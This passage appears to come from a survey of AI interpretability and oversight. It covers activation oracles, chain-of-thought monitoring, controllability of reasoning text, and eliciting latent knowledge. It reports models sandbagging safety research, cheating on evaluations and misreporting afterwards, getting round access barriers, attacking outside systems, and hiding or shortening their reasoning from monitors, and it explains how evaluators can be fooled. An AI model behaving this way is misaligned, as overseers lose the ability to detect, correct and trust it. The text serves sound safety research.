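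*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies another problem. An oracle may be able to reconstruct the original text from the activity and then answer as any reader of that text would. Suppose an admissions agent reads a patient's record, and an overseer asks an oracle whether the agent thinks the patient is in danger. The oracle might reconstruct the word "asthma" and reply "yes" from its own medical knowledge, even if the agent had concluded that asthma makes patients safer. The secret words are better evidence because they did not appear in the text. The paper proposes improving the training questions and giving the oracle activity from several layers at once, though it predicts that a better basic training task would help most.

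Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that turns a model's internal activity into text, partly because the output of attribution graphs and similar tools is still hard to interpret. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, one part of the tool writes a description of the activity, and another tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Both parts receive a higher reward when the rebuilt activity is closer to the original. This reward is meant as a check on the descriptions, because omitting something important would make the activity harder to rebuild, but the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true.

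Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 in a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. The model refused on ethical grounds and never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the tool's description of the model's activity included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool detected awareness of being tested more than 5% of the time, though in most of them the model almost never mentioned it. This matters to overseers because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

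### From concepts to beliefs

A feature for "flu" shows that a network is representing flu, but not whether the network believes that flu is spreading, doubts it, or is only considering the possibility. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to recover propositional attitudes, which combine an attitude, such as believing or wanting, with a proposition, such as "it is hot outside". People usually explain one another's behaviour in these terms, and Chalmers expects such explanations to be just as important for AI.

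Chalmers sets the field the challenge of "thought logging", which means building a system that records an AI's relevant attitudes as they change. For the agent that decides whether to call in nurses, a log might contain these entries:

- Believes, with probability 0.8, that the ward will be busy if flu breaks out.
- Believes, with probability 0.3, that flu has broken out.
- Wants enough nurses on busy days.

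An overseer could dispute any of these lines, as the fire commander disputed a rule in RADAR's model. The first line states a causal belief, the kind of entry the overseer of an admissions agent would most need to see. An attribution graph contains no equivalent. It can show that "flu" raised the activity of "call nurses", but that arrow could reflect either a belief about how flu affects wards or just a habit. Oracles answer in whole sentences, but they have no agreed way to distinguish what a network believes from what it merely represents.

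### The field in 2026

The leading teams have become less interested in complete explanations. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. It now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months, especially detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

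Lindsey gives two reasons why tracing a model's internal steps matters for oversight. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so overseers may lose the evidence they now get from reading it. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to these decisions. Investigators can often answer a question like "did the model think this was a simulation?" without mapping the whole network.

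Some tools now identify the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning but not the causal links between them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that lists the concepts a model represents at each layer. It finds intermediate steps more reliably, which in the Dallas example would mean finding "Texas". A researcher would still have to intervene on such a step to learn whether it affected the answer.

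Researchers have also begun to disagree about whether networks are as jumbled as they had assumed. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argues that most neurons in large language models represent one central concept. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this important but rejects the more excited claims that it has nearly solved interpretability. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. If neurons are readable enough, researchers could draw attribution graphs from the original network instead of a replacement that may work differently.

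### One word and a whole afternoon

An attribution graph explains one token. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens in an afternoon while repairing software. At three hours per graph, explaining all of them would take 300,000 hours, or 150 years of full-time work. An investigator would look only at the important decisions, but would first have to find them.

The graphs would not combine into a model of the agent either, because the corrections and attention patterns in each one apply only to its own prompt. An arrow that matters in one graph may be absent from the next. Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across all prompts. This worked for the addition of small numbers, but in general these connections were harder to interpret because many are interference with no real role.

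The examples of planning are also short. Before Haiku began the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit", were already active. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the line end with "habit" instead. In a sample of 25 other poems, inserting the features for a chosen word at this point made the line end with that word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that Haiku plans ahead, but the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and the plan covered a single line.

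An agent that works for hours also keeps part of its plan outside the network, in notes and reasoning that it writes and later rereads. Its overseers can read these too, without special tools.

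## Reading the written reasoning of language models

An agent built on a language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts. This chain of thought is the most widely used form of exposed reasoning because an overseer can read it without special tools. A hospital admissions agent might write that asthmatic patients with pneumonia rarely die, so this patient can go home. A doctor who read that could immediately spot the false causal belief, without examining the network's internals or offering the agent a series of bets.

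People can't read everything that agents write, so another language model usually reads it instead. In chain-of-thought monitoring, this second model reads the agent's reasoning, often alongside its actions, and flags anything suspicious. Software can then block the action or pass it to a person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, describes this kind of monitoring wherever the model uses tools. Within OpenAI, the system can alert people with the power to stop the work.

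A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is reliable only if the written reasoning is accurate. Haiku added two numbers by one method and then described a different one, but it wrote that description after it had found the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model can use it to reach the answer. Whether the model must use it depends on how much computation the answer requires.

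### Why long computations pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) is a position paper with 41 authors from universities, nonprofits, the British government and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It gives two reasons why a model's text might reveal its reasoning. The model may be unable to do the task without writing, or it may simply tend to write its reasoning down.

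Necessity comes from the structure of the network. Information moves from earlier layers to later ones and never back. If a late layer produces a result that an early layer needs, the network has to write something down and read it in again as part of its input. The text therefore serves as working memory. If each layer can carry out one step of a calculation, then

longest possible chain of steps = L × (T + 1)

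where L is the number of layers and T is the number of tokens the model writes before its answer. With 100 layers, a problem that needs 80 steps in sequence might require no text at all. One that needs 350 steps would require at least three tokens. In practice a model needs many more, because a single token carries little information and few layers will do exactly what the problem calls for.

This argument implies that some of the reasoning is in the text, but not that anyone can understand it. A model could in principle use words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly don't, because they learned to write from human text. The text might also leave out the part an overseer cares about, since a model could write down some of its reasoning and do the rest internally.

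Models also tend to write down their reasoning when they don't need to. This habit covers more cases than necessity does, but it is less dependable because it can disappear when the training changes. Models that exploited a flaw in a task have often announced it in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Reading the reasoning has also helped developers notice broken tests and models that only pretended to share the developers' goals. Korbak and colleagues don't know how many of these discoveries depended on the model needing to write out its reasoning and how many on habit.

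This division is awkward for an overseer who wants to see an agent's causal model, because the argument from necessity applies to long plans, but many false causal beliefs are short. An admissions agent could apply the asthma rule in one step, without writing anything. A plan for moving 40 patients between wards would probably have to appear in the text, because each move depends on the ones before it.

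### How training can change what a model writes

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning and usually reward only the final answer, so training changes the chain of thought only in ways that help the model answer correctly. The chain of thought can therefore contain things that would lower the reward if they appeared in the answer, including an intention to misbehave. Older language models wrote out their reasoning when a user asked them to, but that reasoning was less trustworthy because they were trained to look helpful and harmless in everything they wrote.

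Rewarding the reasoning directly would remove this advantage. If a developer penalised every chain of thought that mentioned exploiting a flaw in a test, the model could avoid the penalty by no longer exploiting flaws or by no longer mentioning them, and it would get the same reward either way. Training the answers to please people may also affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same network writes both. And if developers rely more and more on rewards for correct answers, nothing in the training keeps the reasoning in readable English. In earlier experiments, language models trained with rewards of this kind drifted away from it.

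Korbak and colleagues leave open whether developers should ever reward a model's reasoning. Doing so might teach models to reason more safely, or help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to check. They want more research on the trade-off.

OpenAI had a policy against grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but found that it had accidentally done so with several models it had released, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in how well monitors could read these models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment by the safety organisation Redwood Research, concludes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused. This is mildly reassuring about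 small amounts of accidental grading, but OpenAI still expects that enough of it would make chains of thought less informative.

### What the 41 researchers asked of developers

The position paper recommends that companies developing the most advanced models work out standard ways to measure how monitorable a chain of thought is, and publish the results in each model's system card, with the methods and their limits. It also recommends that companies consider the scores when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it.

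The third recommendation has the most practical consequences. If the scores fall during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. A developer considering a new architecture without readable reasoning might reject it, or adopt it and explain the decision in the system card. The paper also allows for trade-offs, such as accepting a slightly less readable model if a new training method makes it much better behaved.

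The researchers took no position on whether companies should show the reasoning to users. Showing it would let users report problems, even if it didn't affect their own decisions. But it would also pressure companies to train models to write reasoning that looks safe, which might make the reasoning less honest.

OpenAI has followed some of this advice. It reports monitorability in its system cards, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the company's test data and code for scoring the results. Other developers can now run the same tests, which any common standard would require.

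### Planting a hint

In 2025, researchers commonly tested whether a chain of thought was faithful by planting a hint. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was C. If the model switched to C, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned it.

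An invented example shows how to score such a test. A model chooses C on 10 of 100 questions without the hint and on 50 with it, so the hint accounts for about 40 of those 50 answers. If the written reasoning mentions the hint in 12 of the 40, it discloses the model's reason 30% of the time.

Korbak and colleagues cite tests of faithfulness as evidence that chains of thought are incomplete. They also object that these tests typically use simple questions rather than the long tasks that agents carry out, and don't separate what a model has to write from what it merely tends to write. Following a hint takes hardly any computation, so a hint test mostly measures the tendency. A low score suggests that an overseer could miss something like the asthma rule, but it is weak evidence about whether a model could carry out a 350-step plan without writing out its reasoning.

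A more direct test is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the agent that schedules nurses writes that flu has broken out, so the ward will be busy, and then calls in extra staff. A researcher changes the sentence to say that there is no flu and lets the agent continue from there. If it still calls in extra staff, the sentence may not have affected its decision. This result isn't conclusive, because the agent may, for instance, have reread the original records and ignored the edit.

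*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a measure that takes less work. A language model reads the chain of thought and scores its legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and its coverage (whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These scores would detect reasoning that was turning into gibberish or skipping more steps, but not a false account like Haiku's, which was legible and left nothing out.

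### From faithfulness to monitorability

OpenAI's researchers have largely stopped trying to establish faithfulness. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which they published in December 2025, argues that most practical purposes don't require it, only that an overseer can identify particular facts about the agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. This standard is sensible for catching misconduct but less adequate for correcting an agent's causal model, because a monitor has nothing suspicious to flag when the agent sincerely holds a false belief.

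In the study's tests, one model does a task and a second, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. There are three kinds of question:

- Did a planted change, such as a hint, influence the answer?
- Which steps did the model take, on a task that has only a few valid solutions?
- Does the result have a certain property, for example code that passes its tests by cheating?

The score has to penalise monitors that miss things as well as monitors that flag everything, so it multiplies two rates:

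score = share of true cases detected × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that detects 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that flags all work as cheating scores 0, even though it detects all the cheating, because it clears none of the honest work.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that could see a model's reasoning did better than monitors that saw only its actions, and longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. The leading models of the time were generally monitorable, though not perfectly.

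In the same set of tests, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to shorter chains of thought that omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and are sometimes empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote at greater length, as one would expect from the argument from necessity.

On two tests, a gap remained even in longer texts. One of these, about health questions, repeated the pattern of the 2025 hint tests. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra gave what looked like an independent justification. Yet Astra acknowledged the influence in its final answers more often than its predecessor had. A monitor would have done better than before by reading only the answers and worse by reading only the reasoning, so a model's private reasoning is not always the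 best place to learn its reasons.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar gaps when it looked at cheating on cybersecurity tests. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI ran five leading models 475 times each. All five broke the rules in some runs, often without reasoning about it in the text. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. When asked afterwards, models identified their own cheating and called it wrong less than half the time.

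OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (November 2026), as quoted by Zvi, reports that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with 16% in matched tasks framed as capabilities research. It also reports that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Astra's reasoning rarely contained an obvious decision to do less, but the gap fell to 0.75 percentage points when OpenAI excluded every run that expressed even brief ethical doubts, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

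OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists Astra's reduced monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. The company released the model anyway, partly because its tests showed that Astra broke fewer rules. In one test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and counted 34 serious flags for Astra, compared with 73 for the previous model. But it judged misbehaviour in that test by reading the chain of thought, so a model that writes less could receive fewer flags without behaving any better.

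In other tests, which measured the models' actions, Astra tried to get round barriers such as access errors in 19% of the runs where it met them, compared with 64% for the older model. So the improvement is probably real, but its size in the replayed tasks is uncertain for the same reason that monitoring has become harder.

### Controlling the text on request

A chain of thought is better evidence if the model can't easily choose what it looks like. In March 2026, OpenAI and academic researchers published a study of how far models can alter their reasoning text when asked. They created more than 13,000 tasks by taking questions from existing benchmarks and adding instructions about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. A model's "controllability" is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

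The 13 models tested were bad at following instructions about what to write in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports success rates from 0.1% to 15.4% for the frontier models of the time. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a top score of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model that may not have counted as frontier. It also reports that the same models followed such instructions between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time in their final answers, so misunderstanding the instructions doesn't explain the low scores. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", wrote in its reasoning that it had already used the word, then used it four more times.

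Training seemed to help overseers by reducing models' control over their written reasoning. In one small open model, control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Control also fell as models reasoned for longer, though larger models had somewhat more of it. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk for the time being, but said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low. It began to report each new model's level of control as an early warning.

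The warning came six months later. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, the Astra system card gives these figures:

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Longer texts are harder to control, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with the March range. But the three models faced the same tasks at the same lengths, and the difference appeared on all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. Control also rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, the opposite of the earlier finding.

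OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the written reasoning by grading it. It has found that control over this text rose along with the ability to solve problems without it, and one example suggests why the two might be connected. Researchers asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models not to think about the question in their reasoning. The two older models still named a candidate in the text. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. It evidently didn't need the text to recall the name, so it could write about something else.

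How a model follows an instruction is only a proxy for what it would do unprompted. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on AISI's tests, notes that the institute also found recent models better at leaving out specified content when told to. The report gives no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. The models still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's evidence likewise suggests that when Astra needs to reason in writing to complete a task, the reasoning still appears in a form that people can recognise, although Astra now needs to do this for a narrower range of tasks.

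### What is known about Astra's architecture

AISI has measured how far models can reason without writing any working. It gave them mathematics problems and estimated how long the hardest ones they could solve would take a student who is good at competitions. According to 凤凰网, the figure was about 40 minutes for Astra and no more than about 6 minutes for the models tested before it. OpenAI found the same thing even on tasks where the model had to give a number immediately, which left no room for working in the answer itself.

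One possible explanation is a change in the network's design. In a "looped" transformer, also described as having recurrent depth, the network runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. If it goes through them r times, then

longest possible chain of steps = L × r × (T + 1)

The 100-layer network had to write at least three tokens to complete 350 steps. With four loops, it could complete up to 400 steps without writing any. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that designs that allow longer reasoning inside the network could remove the need to put it into words.

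OpenAI's documents establish very little about whether Astra works this way. The system card's section on data and training covers data filtering and reinforcement learning, but not the network's structure. In September 2026 the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka still discussed the looped design as a rumour and questioned whether it was related to hidden reasoning. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* later stated that OpenAI had changed its architecture to let models compute for longer before producing each token, which seemed to make them more capable and might make their reasoning less transparent.

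Understanding AI also reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October had been raising concerns about the legibility of its models. All three, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, are authors of the 2025 position paper. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

The system card's one specific claim about the effect of the architecture is that OpenAI is "quite confident" architectural changes do not account for the difference in controllability, or how well Astra follows instructions about its reasoning. The claim doesn't address why Astra can do so much more without reasoning in writing, although the card reports that this ability and controllability rose together.

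In November, OpenAI published a study of how its training had changed from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the study identified four factors that affect how transparent a model's reasoning is, and attributed the decline in transparency to architectural choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power as well as greater capability. According to the study, a model's ability to alter its reasoning is an indirect sign of risk and doesn't prove an intention to deceive. It predicts that more capable models will require new methods of oversight that check actions, results and internal activity as well as the text.

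The September claim and the November finding are compatible, because architecture could reduce how much reasoning a model needs to write without being the reason it follows instructions about that text. Measuring each factor's contribution would require comparing models that differ in only one of them, which outsiders can't do with Astra. It is clearer that reasoning is getting harder to monitor than why. OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that this newer model's reasoning was even harder to monitor in some tests.

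Cost may be the most stubborn obstacle to keeping reasoning readable. In earlier work, OpenAI found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to oversee but uses more computing power for the same result. A company that answers millions of requests a day therefore has a financial reason to prefer the model that writes less, even if nobody there wants to make its reasoning harder to read.

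### Oversight and accountability

Before Astra appeared, governments had begun to treat readable reasoning as something that could be lost. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report that AISI published in May, examines which properties of current models overseers depend on and how those properties might disappear. It draws on a literature review and 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, governments, nonprofits and universities. The report divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Written reasoning can help with each, so losing it would weaken all three.

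In December the institute followed this with results from its own tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that the weakening matters more because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended.

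AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well one can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Under this definition, a model with unreadable reasoning could still be monitorable if its actions revealed enough. According to the primer, monitoring should detect mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. An admissions agent that believed the asthma rule would be making such a mistake. Its actions would look like normal discharges until patients began to die, so its overseers' chance of catching the mistake sooner would depend heavily on whether it had written down its reasons.

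In *Suspicious Minds*, the lawyers Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that progress in capabilities must not come at the expense of scrutiny. They wrote the piece for the legal publication Lawfare after a summer in which agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems. A log of actions can show that an agent entered a company's server, but may not show whether the agent thought the server was part of a simulation. In some of the incidents, models had wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

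AI companies have been less absolute. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning is fragile and could be lost to commercial as well as technical pressures. It recommends investing in research and common standards. But it also says that other considerations may outweigh monitorability, and that supervising the reasoning directly might be right even if this made the text less informative.

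That position is reasonable if developers can show by other means that a model is well behaved. At present they often rely on reading the chain of thought, as OpenAI did with its 54,218 replayed tasks. A developer who accepts less readable reasoning in exchange for better behaviour therefore loses some of the evidence that the behaviour is better.

OpenAI has acknowledged a version of this problem. The Astra system card says the company will not accept further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. The commitment gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot tell how close Astra or its successors have come to it. OpenAI is considering alternatives, including monitoring a model's internal activity and "confessions", in which the model reports what it did wrong.

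## Training an agent to report what it believes

An overseer could ask an agent questions instead of relying on whatever it writes down. The answers are useful only if they report what the agent believes, and developers would have to train the agent to give such answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this training is hard when the question is about something the overseer can't check. "Latent" here means hidden from the person asking.

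### A diamond and a camera that can be fooled

Their example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't work out how to operate the building's many mechanisms, so an AI system does it:

1. A predictor takes the latest camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
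2. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best.

Some sequences produce excellent footage even though the diamond is gone. A convincing fake may be in its place, or something may have tampered with the camera. The search favours these sequences as much as ones that keep the diamond safe because it is based only on the footage. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool every camera, and the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system itself.

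If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a robbery, it must somehow represent the fake or the tampering. Developers could add a "reporter", a part of the network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answers were honest, the owner could reject any plan that ends in a theft without understanding how the theft works.

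### Two reporters with the same score

Developers can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. They might use recordings in which a weak AI operates the vault and people can always tell what happened. They would then hope that the reporter stays honest when a stronger AI does something they can't follow.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's beliefs into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage.

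| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | In the room | In the room |
| A thief took it and left the pedestal empty | Gone | Gone |
| A thief took it and left a perfect fake | Gone | In the room |

The training data can include only cases like the first two, where both reporters answer correctly. If people mislabel even one recording, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces their mistake.

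Christiano and colleagues look for better training data by playing a game in which one side proposes a method and the other describes a case where it would fail. For example, one person could operate the vault and try to fool a second person, and the developers could use the operator's account as the correct answer. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would then do badly. But a reporter that imitated an observer who checked for every trick a human could think of would do as well as an honest one. That imitator would still miss a theft that depended on physics unknown to humans. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a network to exploit a fact may take much less computing power than training assistants to explain it.

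### A weather report without sunshine

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically, using causal influence diagrams. In their main example, an agent reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Write Y for sunshine, M for the three measurements, Q for the question, D for the agent's answer and U for its reward. The arrows are:

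Y → M
M, Q → D
M, Q, D → U

Sunshine affects the measurements, but no instrument records it. There is no arrow from Y to D because the agent can't observe sunshine directly, and none from Y to U because the developers can't either. The developers can check an answer about the temperature against the report, but not an answer about sunshine.

The definitions of truthfulness and honesty use two causal models. The true model, M*, describes how the weather and the measurements actually work, and the subjective model, M^A, describes how the agent believes they work. Friedl and colleagues assume that both contain the same variables and that the agent reads its measurements correctly. Otherwise, the agent may be wrong. Write o for everything the agent observes and P_A for probabilities in its own model. An answer y to a question about Y is

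truthful if Y = y
honest if P_A(Y = y | o) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′

An honest answer is the agent's best guess. If the agent thinks there is an 80% chance of sun, "sunny" is an honest answer even if the day turns out cloudy.

An honest agent can fail to be truthful for two reasons, which Friedl and colleagues illustrate with football referees. The agent may lack information, like a referee whose assistants are right 99% of the time and who occasionally repeats one of their errors in good faith. Or it may have the information but rely on a false causal model, like a referee who wrongly believes that the assistants have taken bribes and honestly overrules their accurate calls.

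### When honest answers are true

The first theorem covers agents with neither problem. If a capable agent has enough information to settle a question, its honest answers are exactly the true ones.

More formally, suppose that whatever the agent observes, the true model gives one value of Y a probability of 1. Let δ be the agent's regret, the most reward it loses under any change in conditions compared with the best possible policy. Richens and Everitt's theorem about recovering causal models implies that the errors in the agent's model are at most proportional to δ. Friedl and colleagues use this to show that, for some constant C,

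P_A(true value of Y | o) ≥ 1 − C × δ

When C × δ is below one half, the agent gives the true value a probability above one half, so the true value must be its best guess. If C were 4, for instance, an agent with a regret of 0.1 would give the true value a probability of at least 60%. Richens and Everitt's restrictions also apply to the theorem, including the requirement that the agent's answer not affect its surroundings.

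Developers can't see an agent's beliefs, but they can sometimes check the facts. If they reward true answers, a capable agent's best strategy is to be honest. This holds even if the agent is unsure, because an agent that earns a point for each true answer does best by giving its best guess. But capability alone doesn't produce honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures the honesty of language models separately from their accuracy, reports that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

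### When the evaluator makes mistakes

In practice, an agent's reward depends on what an evaluator believes. Friedl and colleagues add the evaluator's judgment, E, to the diagram. The agent earns 1 point if its answer, D, matches E, and nothing otherwise. They use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would accept. The human simulator is one example.

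Suppose that the evaluator looks only at temperature and rainfall, while the agent also looks at the wind. On the coast, calm days are often foggy. These figures are invented:

| Warm, dry days on the coast | Share of days | Chance of sun |
|---|---|---|
| Windy | 80% | 90% |
| Calm | 20% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 78% |

The evaluator sees that the day is warm and dry and reasonably judges it to be sunny. On a calm day, the agent's honest answer is "no sun", which earns nothing, while "sunny" earns a point. An agent that maximizes its reward will therefore say "sunny" while believing there is no sun.

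Friedl and colleagues prove that this always happens when an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, for some observations o in training,

most probable value of E given o ≠ most probable value of Y given o

Every agent that performs optimally in training is then an evaluation simulator. Random errors by the evaluator don't have this effect. If an otherwise perfect evaluator mismarked one answer in ten at random, a true answer would still earn 0.9 points on average and a false one only 0.1.

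Suppose the developers train the agent inland, where every warm, dry day is sunny, whether it is calm or windy. The evaluator makes no mistakes there, so an honest agent and an evaluation simulator both earn full marks. If the developers then use the agent on the coast, the honest agent will say "no sun" on calm days, while the simulator will say "sunny".

The impossibility theorem generalizes this example. Let S be the set of conditions available for training, such as inland weather. Suppose that:

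- in every condition in S, the evaluator's judgment matches the best guess that the agent's information allows;
- in some condition outside S, the two differ;
- the training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in S, meaning that it might produce any of them.

Then the method might produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof takes five steps.

1. Compare two goals, which are to give the most probable answer and to match the evaluator.
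2. In every condition in S, both goals favour the same answers, so a policy that is optimal for one is optimal for the other.
3. Imagine an agent that understands the environment perfectly and tries to match the evaluator everywhere. By step 2, it performs optimally in S.
4. The training method might produce any agent that performs optimally in S, so it might produce this one.
5. In the condition outside S where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess.

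More inland data wouldn't help, because both agents would give the same answer to every new question. Adding coastal data with the same evaluator would make things worse, because training would then include the evaluator's mistakes, and an optimal agent would have to imitate them. An evaluator who also looked at the wind would solve the problem in this example, but no evaluator can observe everything that matters.

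### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. Training might produce an evaluation simulator half the time or one time in a million. The theorem depends heavily on its third condition, since Friedl and colleagues count a method as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Accepting this condition already means accepting that the feedback doesn't determine which agent will emerge.

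In practice, training favours some networks over others with the same score. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. A direct translator might be simpler than a human simulator, because the predictor already computes where the diamond is, and a human simulator also needs a model of the person watching. But a network that has learned from human writing already has a good model of people. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to make training favour the direct translator and argued that each could fail in the worst case.

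The theorem also covers only feedback on behaviour. If developers could find the agent's belief about fog inside its network, they could reward it for reporting that belief, but the agent might instead learn to hide the belief from their tools. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes training language models against lie detectors, which could teach them either to be honest or to evade the detectors. Deception fell when the detector caught a large share of lies, the training used answers other than those the model had just generated, and a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

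Friedl and colleagues consider only questions about the values of variables, which seriously limits what an overseer could learn about an agent's causal model. The overseer of an admissions agent could ask whether a patient will survive, but not whether asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous, which is the question that would reveal the false rule. There is little reason to expect that training honest answers to causal questions would be easier, because an evaluator who was wrong about a cause would reward the same error in the agent.

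Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that answer questions without acting as agents, including a proposed design called Scientist AI.

### When the agent has different concepts

The assumption that both models contain the same variables leaves out ontology mismatch, which Christiano and colleagues consider a central problem. In an ontology mismatch, the agent's concepts don't correspond to any that its overseers have.

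Translating between different sets of concepts can be easy. The vault's owner might think of the diamond's location as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country", while the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A reporter could find the point that contains the diamond and check which of the owner's categories it falls under.

Translation is harder if the predictor has no concept of a diamond. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that represents the world only as atoms, though they think this is unlikely. They also imagine one that forecasts social change using principles that never refer to what individual people believe or want. They worry most about networks whose calculations are too messy to match any concept a person would recognise.

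A mismatch is a problem for the definition of honesty as well as for training. The definition compares the probabilities the agent gives to different values of Y, and if Y isn't in the agent's model, those probabilities don't exist. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that it is then unclear what an honest answer would be. A human simulator can still answer, because it only needs to predict what people would say. Training seems more likely to produce a human simulator as the mismatch grows.

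### Models with secrets

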